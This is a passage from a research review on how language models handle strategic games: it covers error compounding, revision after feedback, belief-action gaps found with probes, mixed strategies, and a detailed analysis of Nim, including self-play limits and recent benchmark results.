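| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Small improvements compound in the same way. Raising per-move accuracy from 95% to 97% raises the chance of playing 20 moves without a mistake from 36% to 54%, so even a modest benefit from single-answer training could matter against an opponent who exploits every mistake.

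The table assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a model plays perfectly in half of its games and makes 90% of its moves correctly in the other half. It still averages 95%, but it plays 20 moves without a mistake in 56% of games. If instead every game contains ten moves that the model always gets right and ten that it gets right 90% of the time, it plays all 20 without a mistake in 35% of games.

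One mistake can also make the next more likely, for instance by leading to an unfamiliar position. The 95% average then includes the weaker play after a first mistake, so accuracy before that mistake must be higher than 95%. As a result, more than 36% of games will be played without a mistake, but the others may go very badly.

The 36% is also a poor guide to results when a player can recover from mistakes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports on text adventures that a perfect player could finish in four steps. A small model trained on them succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of six steps and 88% with a limit of 16. The extra steps may also have helped the model learn, but the untrained model improved with the higher limit too, from 5% to 17%.

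In a game, recovery depends partly on the opponent. Suppose the model starts in a winning position and each of its moves has a 5% chance of throwing the win away. Whenever the model has lost its advantage, the opponent's next reply has a 20% chance of giving it back. If $w_t$ is the chance that the model has a winning position after round $t$, then

$$w_{t+1}=0.95\,w_t+0.2\,(1-0.95\,w_t).$$

This chance settles at about 83%. Against a perfect opponent, who never gives the advantage back, it is 36% after 20 rounds and still falling. The same model, with the same error rate, can therefore look strong or weak depending on its opponent.

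### Revising a failed answer

A model might also recover by changing its approach after a failure. Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether single-answer training leaves a model able to do this. Both mainly used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and mathematics problems. (Confusingly, both first authors are called Liu, and neither group is the one behind *SPIRAL*.)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on single answers and then gave it up to five attempts at each problem, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, the model gave the same answer every time. They also compared published models before and after single-answer reinforcement learning, and the share of different answers fell in every case. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and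 from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

They explain this by the way training concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, the chance that two independent attempts agree is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2\;\ge\;e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. As the entropy falls, the minimum chance of repetition rises. For example, a model that ignored the feedback and gave one wrong answer 93% of the time would give it five times in a row in 0.93⁵ ≈ 70% of cases.

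The 70% figure covers only problems that the model failed five times, so it is limited to cases where the model was stuck. Still, training with "try again" messages seemed to help. The model solved 79.7% of problems within five attempts after single-answer training and 88.5% after training with these messages.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite. They tested each model on eight independent attempts and on up to eight attempts in one conversation, with feedback after each wrong answer. The model trained on single answers did about as well in conversation as the models trained with feedback, and better on independent attempts.

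| | Study favouring feedback | Study favouring single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main training problems | Competition-style (MATH) | Grade-school (GSM8K) |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Feedback | A request to try again | A message that the answer or its format is wrong, and a request to reflect |
| Attempts in testing | 5 | 8 |
| Reward for a late success | Reduced, with a penalty for repeated answers | Full in two versions, reduced in a third |
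| Main test of the single-answer model | Independent attempts | Both kinds of attempt |

Liu, Song and colleagues object that the main comparison in Liu, Wang and colleagues' study was unfair because the single-answer model made independent attempts, while the feedback-trained model could see its earlier failures, which can help it rule out wrong answers. The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that training with feedback improved results when the model had only one attempt, and so had no earlier failures to see.

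The difficulty of the problems may explain more. The single-answer model in Liu, Wang and colleagues' study solved about 93% of the GSM8K problems and 80% of the harder ones, so revision could add much less on GSM8K. The reward matters too. In two of Liu, Song and colleagues' versions, a correct eighth attempt earned as much as a correct first one, so training did little to encourage a correct first answer. When they reduced the reward for later successes, most of the difference between the two kinds of training disappeared.

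The way the models were tested suggests that the findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The model then always chooses its most likely next token, so eight independent attempts should be almost identical and count as one. The single-answer model scored about the same with eight independent attempts as in an eight-turn conversation, which suggests that it rarely corrected a wrong answer when told to try again. The feedback-trained models began with worse answers and caught up, so they must have corrected more. If this reading is right, both studies found that single-answer training produced good first answers and little revision.

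Neither study includes an opponent. The problem stays the same between attempts, and the feedback reliably means that the last answer was wrong. In a board game, the position has changed by the model's next turn, and no one tells the model which earlier move was the mistake. In a repeated game, repeating an action that lost isn't always wrong, since it may have lost only by bad luck. Liu, Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which the question contains all the necessary information, which excludes tasks that require learning an opponent's habits.

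### From an estimate of the opponent to a move

A bad move can come from a bad estimate of the opponent or from a bad choice given a good estimate. To separate the two, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations $h$ from an intermediate layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model named its move. They then trained a linear probe to predict the opponent's strategy:

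$$\hat b=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+c).$$

$\hat b$ contains the estimated probability of each of the opponent's actions, and softmax makes these probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $c$ but does not change the language model. The researchers tested the probe on games they had kept out of its training. When they asked the models directly for the same probabilities, the answers were less accurate than the probe's.

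Next, they calculated the best reply to each decoded estimate:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{a'}\hat b(a')\,u(a,a'),$$

where $u(a,a')$ is the model's payoff when it plays $a$ and the opponent plays $a'$. This reply would have paid more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The difference between the move that an estimate supports and the move the model makes is the belief-action gap.

The 95% figure includes any gain, however small. Since the researchers compared the best reply with the model's average payoff over its possible moves, a model that chose the best reply 99% of the time would still count as improvable. They report that the conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most likely move, but the size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0% and perfect play 100%, Llama scored 34.4%, while best replies to its decoded estimates would have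 scored about 97.5%.

Much of this loss has little to do with the opponent. The researchers drew each payoff evenly from 0 to 10, so in half of the games one action is better for the model whatever the opponent does. (This is true of the example prompt they print.) More generally, let $d_A$ be the extra payoff from playing A instead of B when the opponent plays A, and $d_B$ the extra payoff when the opponent plays B. If the opponent's probability of playing A, $q$, is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, perfect play beats random play by

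$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|q\,d_A+(1-q)\,d_B\big|\approx 1.35$$

points a round. A player who ignores the history and simply picks the action with the higher total payoff gains

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|d_A+d_B\big|\approx 1.17$$

points, which is 87% of the maximum. Llama got 34.4%, so it must often have failed to compare the payoffs properly, whatever it had inferred about the opponent.

The probe may also be making an estimate itself rather than reading one the model has already made. Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history and payoffs. It could not predict the Nash equilibrium, but the probe could partly recover it, so the activations contain some processed information. The predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which can mostly be estimated by counting past moves. The evidence that the model had already made an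 estimate is therefore weakest for the opponent's strategy, which the payoff comparison relies on. The payoff gap doesn't depend entirely on the probe, however, because best replies to the models' stated estimates also earned higher payoffs than the models' actual play.

One identifiable cause is a bias toward particular letters. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was labeled B. Swapping the labels showed that the bias was toward the letter A rather than toward whichever action came first. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

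The researchers also shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. In the matrix games, this moved play towards what it would have been against that opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The decoded information therefore has a small influence on the move.

The estimates themselves also get worse in longer games. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. Each play of A should multiply the odds in favour of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44. The decoded estimates followed this rule fairly well in early rounds. By round 10, the correlation between their changes and the correct changes had fallen below half its initial value, and their changes were generally too small.

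The prompt in these games asked for only a single letter, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. That is a severe restriction for models that usually reason before answering, and it removes the step that single-answer training practises most. Sobotka and colleagues also tested commercial models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned first, showed little of the letter bias, and Claude's reasoning included explicit estimates of the opponent. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, nearly closed the belief-action gap in games with two actions, where best replies to its stated estimates would have scored higher than its actual moves in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%.

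### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning doesn't always lead to the move it supports. Schmied and colleagues tested this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A well-known method called UCB gives each button a score, usually of the form

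$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}.$$

The first term is the button's average reward so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as $n_a$, the number of times the player has pressed that button, grows relative to the total number of presses, $t$. Untried buttons have infinite scores, so the player always presses them first.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even in those cases, they report, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the "greedy" one, which had the highest score among the buttons already tried. (Elsewhere in the paper, the greedy share is 64%.)

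These two buttons can differ only while some buttons remain untried. The model's main error was therefore to calculate that it should try a new button and then stay with one it had already tried. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it came close to UCB's performance. Gemma 2 is a 2024 model without today's reasoning training, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models.

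Smaller versions instead tended to repeat their past actions. When the history contained many presses of the same button, Gemma 2 2B chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if the reward was poor, compared with only 14% for the 27B model. This habit would make mistakes cluster, since each bad move makes the next one more likely.

Training on the bandit problem itself reduced these errors. Reinforcement learning increased the share of buttons that the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points, and training it to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB brought its results close to UCB's. In tic-tac-toe, reinforcement learning raised the 2B model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The model practiced whole sequences of moves, so these results are evidence that models can learn to act better, but not that single-answer training would teach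 them to.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap before and after reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to remember earlier moves, and there was no opponent. The researchers decoded an estimate $b$ of the model's current state, including its location, and inferred from its choices how much value $g$ it seemed to place on each state. For an action $a$, the gap is

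$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[g(T(s,a))\big],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the model takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, if moving up has an expected value of 1.6 and moving left has an expected value of 1, choosing left gives a gap of 0.6.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The model's estimate of its location didn't become easier to decode after reasoning, as the probe's accuracy at identifying the exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the choice of action rather than the estimate of the state.

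The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions in new states, barely better than guessing among four directions, while those fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Part of the drop in the gap may be due to this better fit.

The evidence that the written reasoning affects the move is stronger. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the action associated with that reasoning and only 13–17% to the action it had originally chosen for the prompt. In 66 of the 161 cases where reasoning led the model from an optimal action to a worse one, all six of its reports about the current state of the grid remained correct. In three other cases, the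 model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

### Choosing at random

In some games, a model needs to choose unpredictably, and written reasoning may not help with that. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one version, the prizes in dollars were as follows, with the row player's first:

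| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The row player's equilibrium strategy depends on the column player's prizes, even though the large prize makes Top look attractive. If the row player chooses Top with probability $p$, Left gives the column player $10p+20(1-p)$ and Right gives $20p+10(1-p)$. These are equal when $p$ is one half, so the row player should choose Top half the time. The column player should choose Left with probability 1/8, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for the row player.

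With prizes in these proportions, the models chose Top in 95–99.7% of their replies after reasoning. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time. Against a column player who follows the equilibrium, either row earns $18.75 on average, so always choosing Top loses nothing. But an opponent who learns the habit can always choose Right, which leaves the row player with $10. Foster used one-off games, so no opponent could learn during play, but if a company uses the same model in many negotiations, its rivals might learn the model's habits.

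A model's choices can match the equilibrium on average and still be predictable. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either row, the models' choices were split almost equally, as the equilibrium requires. But the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, so anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted the answer. Gemma 4 chose the first action in all 1,440 replies. The choices were split almost equally only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts.

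Foster also gave the models the probabilities and asked them to choose accordingly, to separate choosing a mixture from carrying it out. None did so reliably without a tool. Yang and Zhang found the same problem with a biased coin. Models that were told the probabilities tended to give the more likely answer. Foster also cites *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), in which models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier work found models match a target distribution better when they can see their previous outputs. In Foster's experiment, however, a record of previous choices wasn't enough.

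The models were much better at following given probabilities when they had access to a random number generator. A model that needs to choose Top half the time can generate a number between 0 and 1 and choose Top if it is below 0.5. But most of the models remained exploitable in the game because they still didn't choose the right probabilities.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that even strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents and exploited those opponents' patterns. This is often the best reply, so failing to randomise isn't always a mistake.

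None of these experiments compares a model before and after single-answer training, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that such training would teach randomising. Suppose a model chooses A with probability $x$ and otherwise B, and a program marks each choice separately with fixed rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. The average reward is

$$x\,r_A+(1-x)\,r_B.$$

If $r_A$ is larger, the best value of $x$ is 1, and if $r_B$ is larger, it is 0. If both choices count as correct, every value of $x$ earns the same reward. GRPO then gives every answer a relative score of zero, so a model that always picks the first option listed will probably keep doing so. A reward for writing down the right probabilities, like the one Nie and colleagues used, avoids this problem, but the model still has to follow those probabilities when it chooses. Rewarding the mixture itself would require a program that scores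 many choices together, or training against an opponent that learns the model's habits.

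## Nim, a game with a short exact rule

Nim has no hidden information, and a one-line rule gives a winning move whenever there is one, so a player never needs to randomise or learn an opponent's habits. If single-answer training teaches careful calculation, Nim should be one of the easier games in which to see the benefit. However, the model behind Recon lost all ten of its Nim matches before its economics training and all ten after it.

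### The Nim-sum

Nim starts with several piles of objects. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single pile. In the standard version, whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901.

The solution uses the Nim-sum, which we get by writing the pile sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. Each column of the result is 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7:

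| Pile | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The rule is that the player to move can force a win if the Nim-sum is not 0, and loses against perfect play if it is 0. The proof has three steps and uses $\oplus$ for addition without carrying.

Suppose the Nim-sum is 0 and a player reduces a pile from $x$ to $y$. The new Nim-sum is $x\oplus y$, which is 0 only if $x=y$. A move has to change the pile, so every move from a Nim-sum of 0 makes it nonzero.

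Now suppose the Nim-sum is some other number $s$. Find the leftmost column in which $s$ has a 1. At least one pile $x$ also has a 1 there. In $x\oplus s$ that 1 becomes a 0 and the columns to its left stay the same, so $x\oplus s$ is smaller than $x$, and the player can cut the pile to that size. The new Nim-sum is

$$s\oplus x\oplus(x\oplus s)=0.$$

An empty board has a Nim-sum of 0. A player who moves to a Nim-sum of 0 can do so again after each of the opponent's moves, and because the objects eventually run out, that player can take the last one.

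The second player therefore wins from 1, 3, 5, 7. Suppose the first player cuts the 7 to 4. The Nim-sum becomes $7\oplus4=3$, or 011 in binary. Its leftmost 1 is in the 2s column, and of the piles 1, 3, 5 and 4, only the 3 has a 1 there. To win, the second player has to cut that pile to $3\oplus3=0$, the only winning reply out of 13 legal moves.

Positions that look alike can have opposite outcomes, since taking a single object from a lost position always produces a won position. Many different-looking boards are also strategically the same, according to *NIM*, a Queen Mary University of London web page with a near-perfect program to play against.

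### When the last object loses

Zhou and colleagues used GTBench, a set of games from Duan and colleagues that includes misère Nim, the version with the opposite rule for the last match. Players start with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 matches and are told to avoid taking the last one.

The winning strategy is the same until a move would leave only piles of one. The player should then leave an odd number of piles, so that the opponent takes the last object. A player who has followed the ordinary rule can always do this. The Nim-sum can't be 0 when exactly one pile has more than one object, so a player who always leaves 0 never leaves such a position, and the opponent eventually has to. The player can then cut the large pile to 1 or 0, whichever leaves an odd number of piles.

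In the misère game, the second player still wins from 1, 3, 5, 7. Duan and colleagues list Nim as a game with a first-player advantage, which is wrong for this start. Removing the pile of 3 is also still the only winning reply in the example. The correct moves differ near the end of the game. With piles of 1 and 4, the ordinary rule is to cut the 4 to 1, but in the misère game that loses because the opponent takes one of the two remaining objects and leaves you the last. The winning move is to take all four.

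### Recon's ten defeats

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of their own model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won seven of its ten Nim matches against GPT-4o-mini, while all three versions of their model won none. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if two equally good players each played ten matches and won seven in total, the same player would win all seven only about 0.3% of the time.

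The researchers attribute the failure to the nature of Nim, whose solution they describe as "a single XOR invariant rather than an incentive-driven best-response problem" (XOR is the programmer's name for $\oplus$). On this reading, economics training improves strategic reasoning but doesn't teach mathematical tricks like the one Nim requires.

The trick is only a shortcut, which weakens this distinction. Every winning move in Nim is a best reply, and backward induction finds it without any binary arithmetic. In misère Nim, a player facing one object has lost, so a player facing a single larger pile wins by leaving one object. A player facing two piles of 2 can leave either one pile of 2 or piles of 1 and 2. The opponent wins from both by leaving a single object, so two piles of 2 is a lost position. Continuing like this settles every position. A game that starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and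 7 has only 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 positions, or 143 if the order of the piles doesn't matter.

Recon had practised backward induction in training, but the Alex and Taylor question has only three rounds with two choices in each. This Nim start has 16 possible first moves, and the game can last 16 turns. We might therefore expect the training to help near the end of a game and do little for the opening. We can't tell whether this happened from the number of wins, because it stayed at zero.

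The XOR explanation also doesn't account for Qwen2.5's seven wins. It seems more likely that a player can beat GPT-4o-mini without the rule than that the small chat model knew the rule and the reasoning model from the same family didn't. Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-4o-mini chose the best move in 75% of the Nim positions they tested, which leaves an opponent plenty of chances.

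The three versions of Zhou and colleagues' model lost 30 matches in a row to GPT-4o-mini, which is bad enough to suggest something other than weak strategy. In Rada and Lisý's tests, a player moving at random won 12 of 100 Nim games against GPT-5 mini, a much newer model. If a random player won only 12% of its matches against GPT-4o-mini, it would have a 2% chance of losing 30 in a row.

### Other possible causes

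Illegal moves could produce a score of zero if Zhou and colleagues counted them as losses rather than replaying those matches. A Nim move names a pile and a number of objects to take, and a model can easily name more objects than the pile contains. Newer models rarely make illegal moves in Nim, though. Only one of Rada and Lisý's 2,700 Nim games ended in an illegal or unreadable move, compared with 45 of their 2,700 tic-tac-toe games.

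A token limit may also have cut off the model's reasoning. Duan and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. In Rada and Lisý's tests, average output per Nim move ranged from about 700 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 11,700 for GPT-5 nano, and eight of the nine models averaged more than 1,024. If Zhou and colleagues kept the limit, it would have cut off a reasoning model far more often than a chat model that answers briefly, which matches the gap between Recon and Qwen2.5. However, the same limit should also have hurt the starting model badly in tic-tac-toe, where it won eight of ten games. Most models write more per move in Nim than in tic-tac-toe, but the difference is probably too small to explain why the starting model won eight games of tic-tac-toe and none of Nim.

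A third possibility is that the model played the wrong version of the game. A player who follows the ordinary Nim-sum (XOR) rule perfectly will take the last object, which loses in misère Nim. So a model could apply the rule without a mistake and lose every match. This would explain a score of exactly zero better than ignorance does, since a player who doesn't know the rule should sometimes win by luck. But the prompt includes the losing condition, so the model would have had to overlook it or apply the familiar rule anyway.

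The match logs could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the logs should contain |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the Nim-sum rule | Legal moves, with most mistakes while the piles are large |
| The model can't work backwards | Legal moves, with mistakes even in positions such as 2, 2, 1 |
| Illegal or unreadable moves | Matches that stop early, with no last object taken |
| Replies cut off | Outputs that reach the token limit without naming a move |
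| Wrong version of the game | Good moves until the end, then cutting 1, 4 to 1, 1 |

Another researcher could rerun the matches with the published code and keep the logs. They could also test the models on positions with three or four objects left. If economics training taught Recon to work backwards, Recon should do better on these positions than the starting model, even if both still lose whole games.

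### Nim in self-play systems

Programs that learn by playing themselves had trouble with Nim before language models did. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained one modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. (This is Bei Zhou, not Yufa Zhou of the Recon paper.) In an impartial game such as Nim, both players have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each player moves only their own pieces.

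In a system of this kind, a neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. A tree search uses both to select which continuations to examine. Training then adjusts the probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and the estimate towards the result of the game. Better outputs from the network improve the search, which then produces better training data.

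Zhou and Riis used Nim boards with five, six and seven piles. The five-pile board starts with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger boards add piles of 11 and 13. The player who takes the last object wins. The network did well on the five-pile opening position, where it gave a probability of 97.9% to removing the pile of 9, which leaves 1, 3, 5, 7. But from 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight objects from the largest pile, when the only winning move is to take seven. The search still hadn't found that move after more than four million simulations. The five-pile board has only 3,840 positions, so backward induction would have solved it with far less computation.

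With seven piles, the network's favourite move was right hardly more often than a random one. Its probabilities were nearly uniform in the opening position, and the search again failed to find a winning move. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the pile of 9 as one of the three winning moves. That leaves a Nim-sum of 4, and the correct move is to take three.)

They also report how often the network correctly judged who was winning, and treat 50% as the score for guessing. The Nim-sum rule gives a different baseline, because most positions are won for the player to move:

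| Piles | Positions | Lost for the player to move | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 10.0% | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 7.5% | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 6.4% | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis tested every position on the five-pile board and random samples on the other two. The network's 90% score with five piles is therefore no better than giving the same answer every time. This makes the network look even weaker than they suggest, but it also makes the fall from 90% to 50% a poor measure of how quickly the task gets harder, and the accuracy of the network's moves is better evidence of that.

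To find the cause, they replaced the network with a table that stores a separate entry for each position. On the five-pile board, the table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. So the search and training procedure could learn this board, and the network was the weak part.

They also changed the rules so that each player owned separate piles, and the network learned this version within ten rounds of training. They conclude that the obstacle in ordinary Nim is parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. That is plausible, but the second experiment supports it less strongly than the first. With separate piles, the best move is always to take one object, so almost any learner would find this game easier.

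Parity is hard for a network to learn because partial information is nearly useless. If we cover one pile in Nim, we can infer almost nothing from the others about whether the Nim-sum is 0, whereas we can usually still guess who is ahead in chess with part of the board covered. A network that improves by picking up useful partial patterns therefore has little to start from, and its poor estimates then produce poor training data.

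*Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*, a news article about Zhou and Riis's work, says that AlphaGo's training method fails on the entire category of impartial games. Zhou and Riis are more careful. They say they did not set out to prove that the method can't master Nim, and they did not test other network designs.

### A limit on shallow networks

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves an impossibility result for a narrower class of networks, which have the same number of layers for any board size and keep their weights and thresholds within fixed limits. These networks belong to a class of circuits called AC⁰, which mathematicians have long known can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

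The link to Nim takes one family of positions. Take a pile of 2 and any number of other piles $b_1,\dots,b_m$, each either 0 or 1. The Nim-sum is 2 or 3, so its leftmost 1 is in the 2s column, and only the pile of 2 has a 1 there. The only winning move is to cut that pile to

$$b_1\oplus b_2\oplus\cdots\oplus b_m,$$

which is 1 if the number of single objects is odd and 0 if it is even. A network that always finds the winning move has therefore computed parity, which this class of network can't do on arbitrarily large boards.

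Riis also describes ways around the limit, such as giving the network the previous position as well. If one player left a Nim-sum of 0 and the opponent then cut a pile from $x$ to $y$, the Nim-sum is now $x\oplus y$, whatever the other piles contain. In the earlier example, the change from 7 to 4 is enough to show that the Nim-sum is 3. With 20 piles and a million training examples, a network given both positions learned to restore the Nim-sum to 0, while one given only the current position did poorly.

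Another way to find the Nim-sum is to play the game out under several simple policies. If both players always take one object, the winner depends only on whether the total number of objects is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the Nim-sum. Other policies, such as taking two whenever possible, give the other digits.

The third way is to go through the piles one at a time, keeping a running total. For 1, 3, 5, 7 the total goes from 1 to 2 to 7 to 0. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do this, so neither the theorem nor the self-play results give much reason to expect it to fail. The theorem covers only growing boards, while 1, 3, 5, 7 fits in 12 binary digits, and Riis says the theorem doesn't determine what networks can learn in practice. A language model has also probably read the rule, whereas the self-play program had to discover it from wins and losses.

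### How current models play

Rada and Lisý's August 2026 results suggest that Nim is no longer much of a challenge. Their benchmark, PlyBench, extends GTBench and takes its games from OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. One part of the program gives every kind of player the same description of the game, and another turns that description into text for a language model, so researchers can change the game, the player or the wording separately.

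Nine models each played 100 games of misère Nim against each of three opponents, starting with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and moving first in half the games. One opponent moved at random, one used MCTS with 1,000 simulations, and one played perfectly. Rada and Lisý set reasoning effort to high for models that had the setting. The last column shows the share of optimal moves against the perfect player, which they report in their main comparison for the six smaller models.

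| Model | Wins against random | Wins against MCTS | Wins against perfect play | Per-move optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 96 | 72 | 44 | 95.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 84 | 47 | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 | 95 | 50 | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88 | 68 | 49 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 98 | 50 | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 98 | 81 | 50 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86 | 50 | – |
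| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 99 | 94 | 50 | – |

A perfect player can't lose when moving second, so a model can win at most 50 games against one. All three frontier models and three of the smaller ones won 50. In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that models almost always lost games like this one to MCTS running the same 1,000 simulations. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100 of its games against MCTS, including the 50 it began from a losing position.

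The per-move scores make the weaker models look better than they are. Against a perfect opponent, a model can make only one scored mistake per game, because every position after it is lost and the measure excludes lost positions. GPT-5 nano scored 95.5%, with six mistakes in roughly 130 scored moves, but those mistakes lost it six of the 50 games it could have won.

GPT-5 mini's results are odder, because it made one mistake against the perfect player but lost 12 games to the random one. Most of those losses probably came in games that GPT-5 mini started. When the model moves second, its opponent starts from a lost position. The perfect player moves at random from lost positions, so the model faces the same kinds of position against either opponent. When the model moves first, the random player usually makes a mistake that gives it a winning position, and the model then has to find winning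 moves in positions that never occur against perfect play. A random player would rarely win 12 of these games unless the model missed many winning moves.

These results don't isolate the effect of single-answer training, since the newer models differ from the 2024 ones in many other ways. Older chat models could already play some Nim positions well. In Oh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose the best move 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than Recon, did so 99% of the time, so Recon's size doesn't explain its defeats either.

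### Less familiar relatives and larger boards

Oh and colleagues included less familiar impartial games in their benchmark, MetaNIM Arena. In Fibonacci Nim, a player may take at most twice as many objects as the opponent just took. In Kayles, players knock down pins and can split a row into two games. In Chomp, players remove blocks from a grid, and nobody knows a simple formula for the best move on a general grid. The table gives the percentage of best moves under a standard prompt that asks the model to reason before acting.

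| Model | Nim | Fibonacci Nim | Kayles | Chomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 33 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 33 | 12 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82 | 42 | 57 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94 | 35 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99 | 42 | 47 | 8 |

Every model did far better at Nim than at its relatives. This doesn't prove that the models were recalling Nim's rule, because the games differ in difficulty as well as fame. But another result from Oh and colleagues also suggests recall. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to restate the game and write down a general strategy before choosing, its Nim score rose from 75% to 100%. It seems to have already been able to produce a good method but didn't always use it. In Chomp, which has no simple formula to recall, the same prompting raised the five models' average only from 18% to 24%.

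These are older models, and current ones may score higher. The gap between the games still matters for interpreting Rada and Lisý's results, because the board they used is small. In misère Nim from 1, 3, 5, 7, only 20 positions are lost for the player to move if we ignore the order of the piles. A player who memorised those 20 could play perfectly by moving to one of them whenever possible, without computing a Nim-sum or looking ahead.

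Larger boards make this much harder. Zhou and Riis's seven-pile board has 41,472 lost positions, compared with 48 for the 1, 3, 5, 7 board, counting different orders separately. A model that computes the Nim-sum needs only a few more lines of working for the extra piles, while one that searches the game tree has far more positions to examine. Testing Recon and its starting model on such a board, under both endings and with enough room to reason, would give a much clearer answer than ten more matches against GPT-4o-mini.

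## Connect Four and chess, games that need search and prior knowledge

In Nim, a player can use a short rule to find a winning move without looking ahead. Nobody has found a rule that short for Connect Four or chess. A player has to look ahead, and usually has to stop well before the end of the game and judge who is better off. The careful analysis that helps with textbook problems is of little use to a player who can't keep track of the pieces or tell a good position from a bad one.

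### From tic-tac-toe to chess

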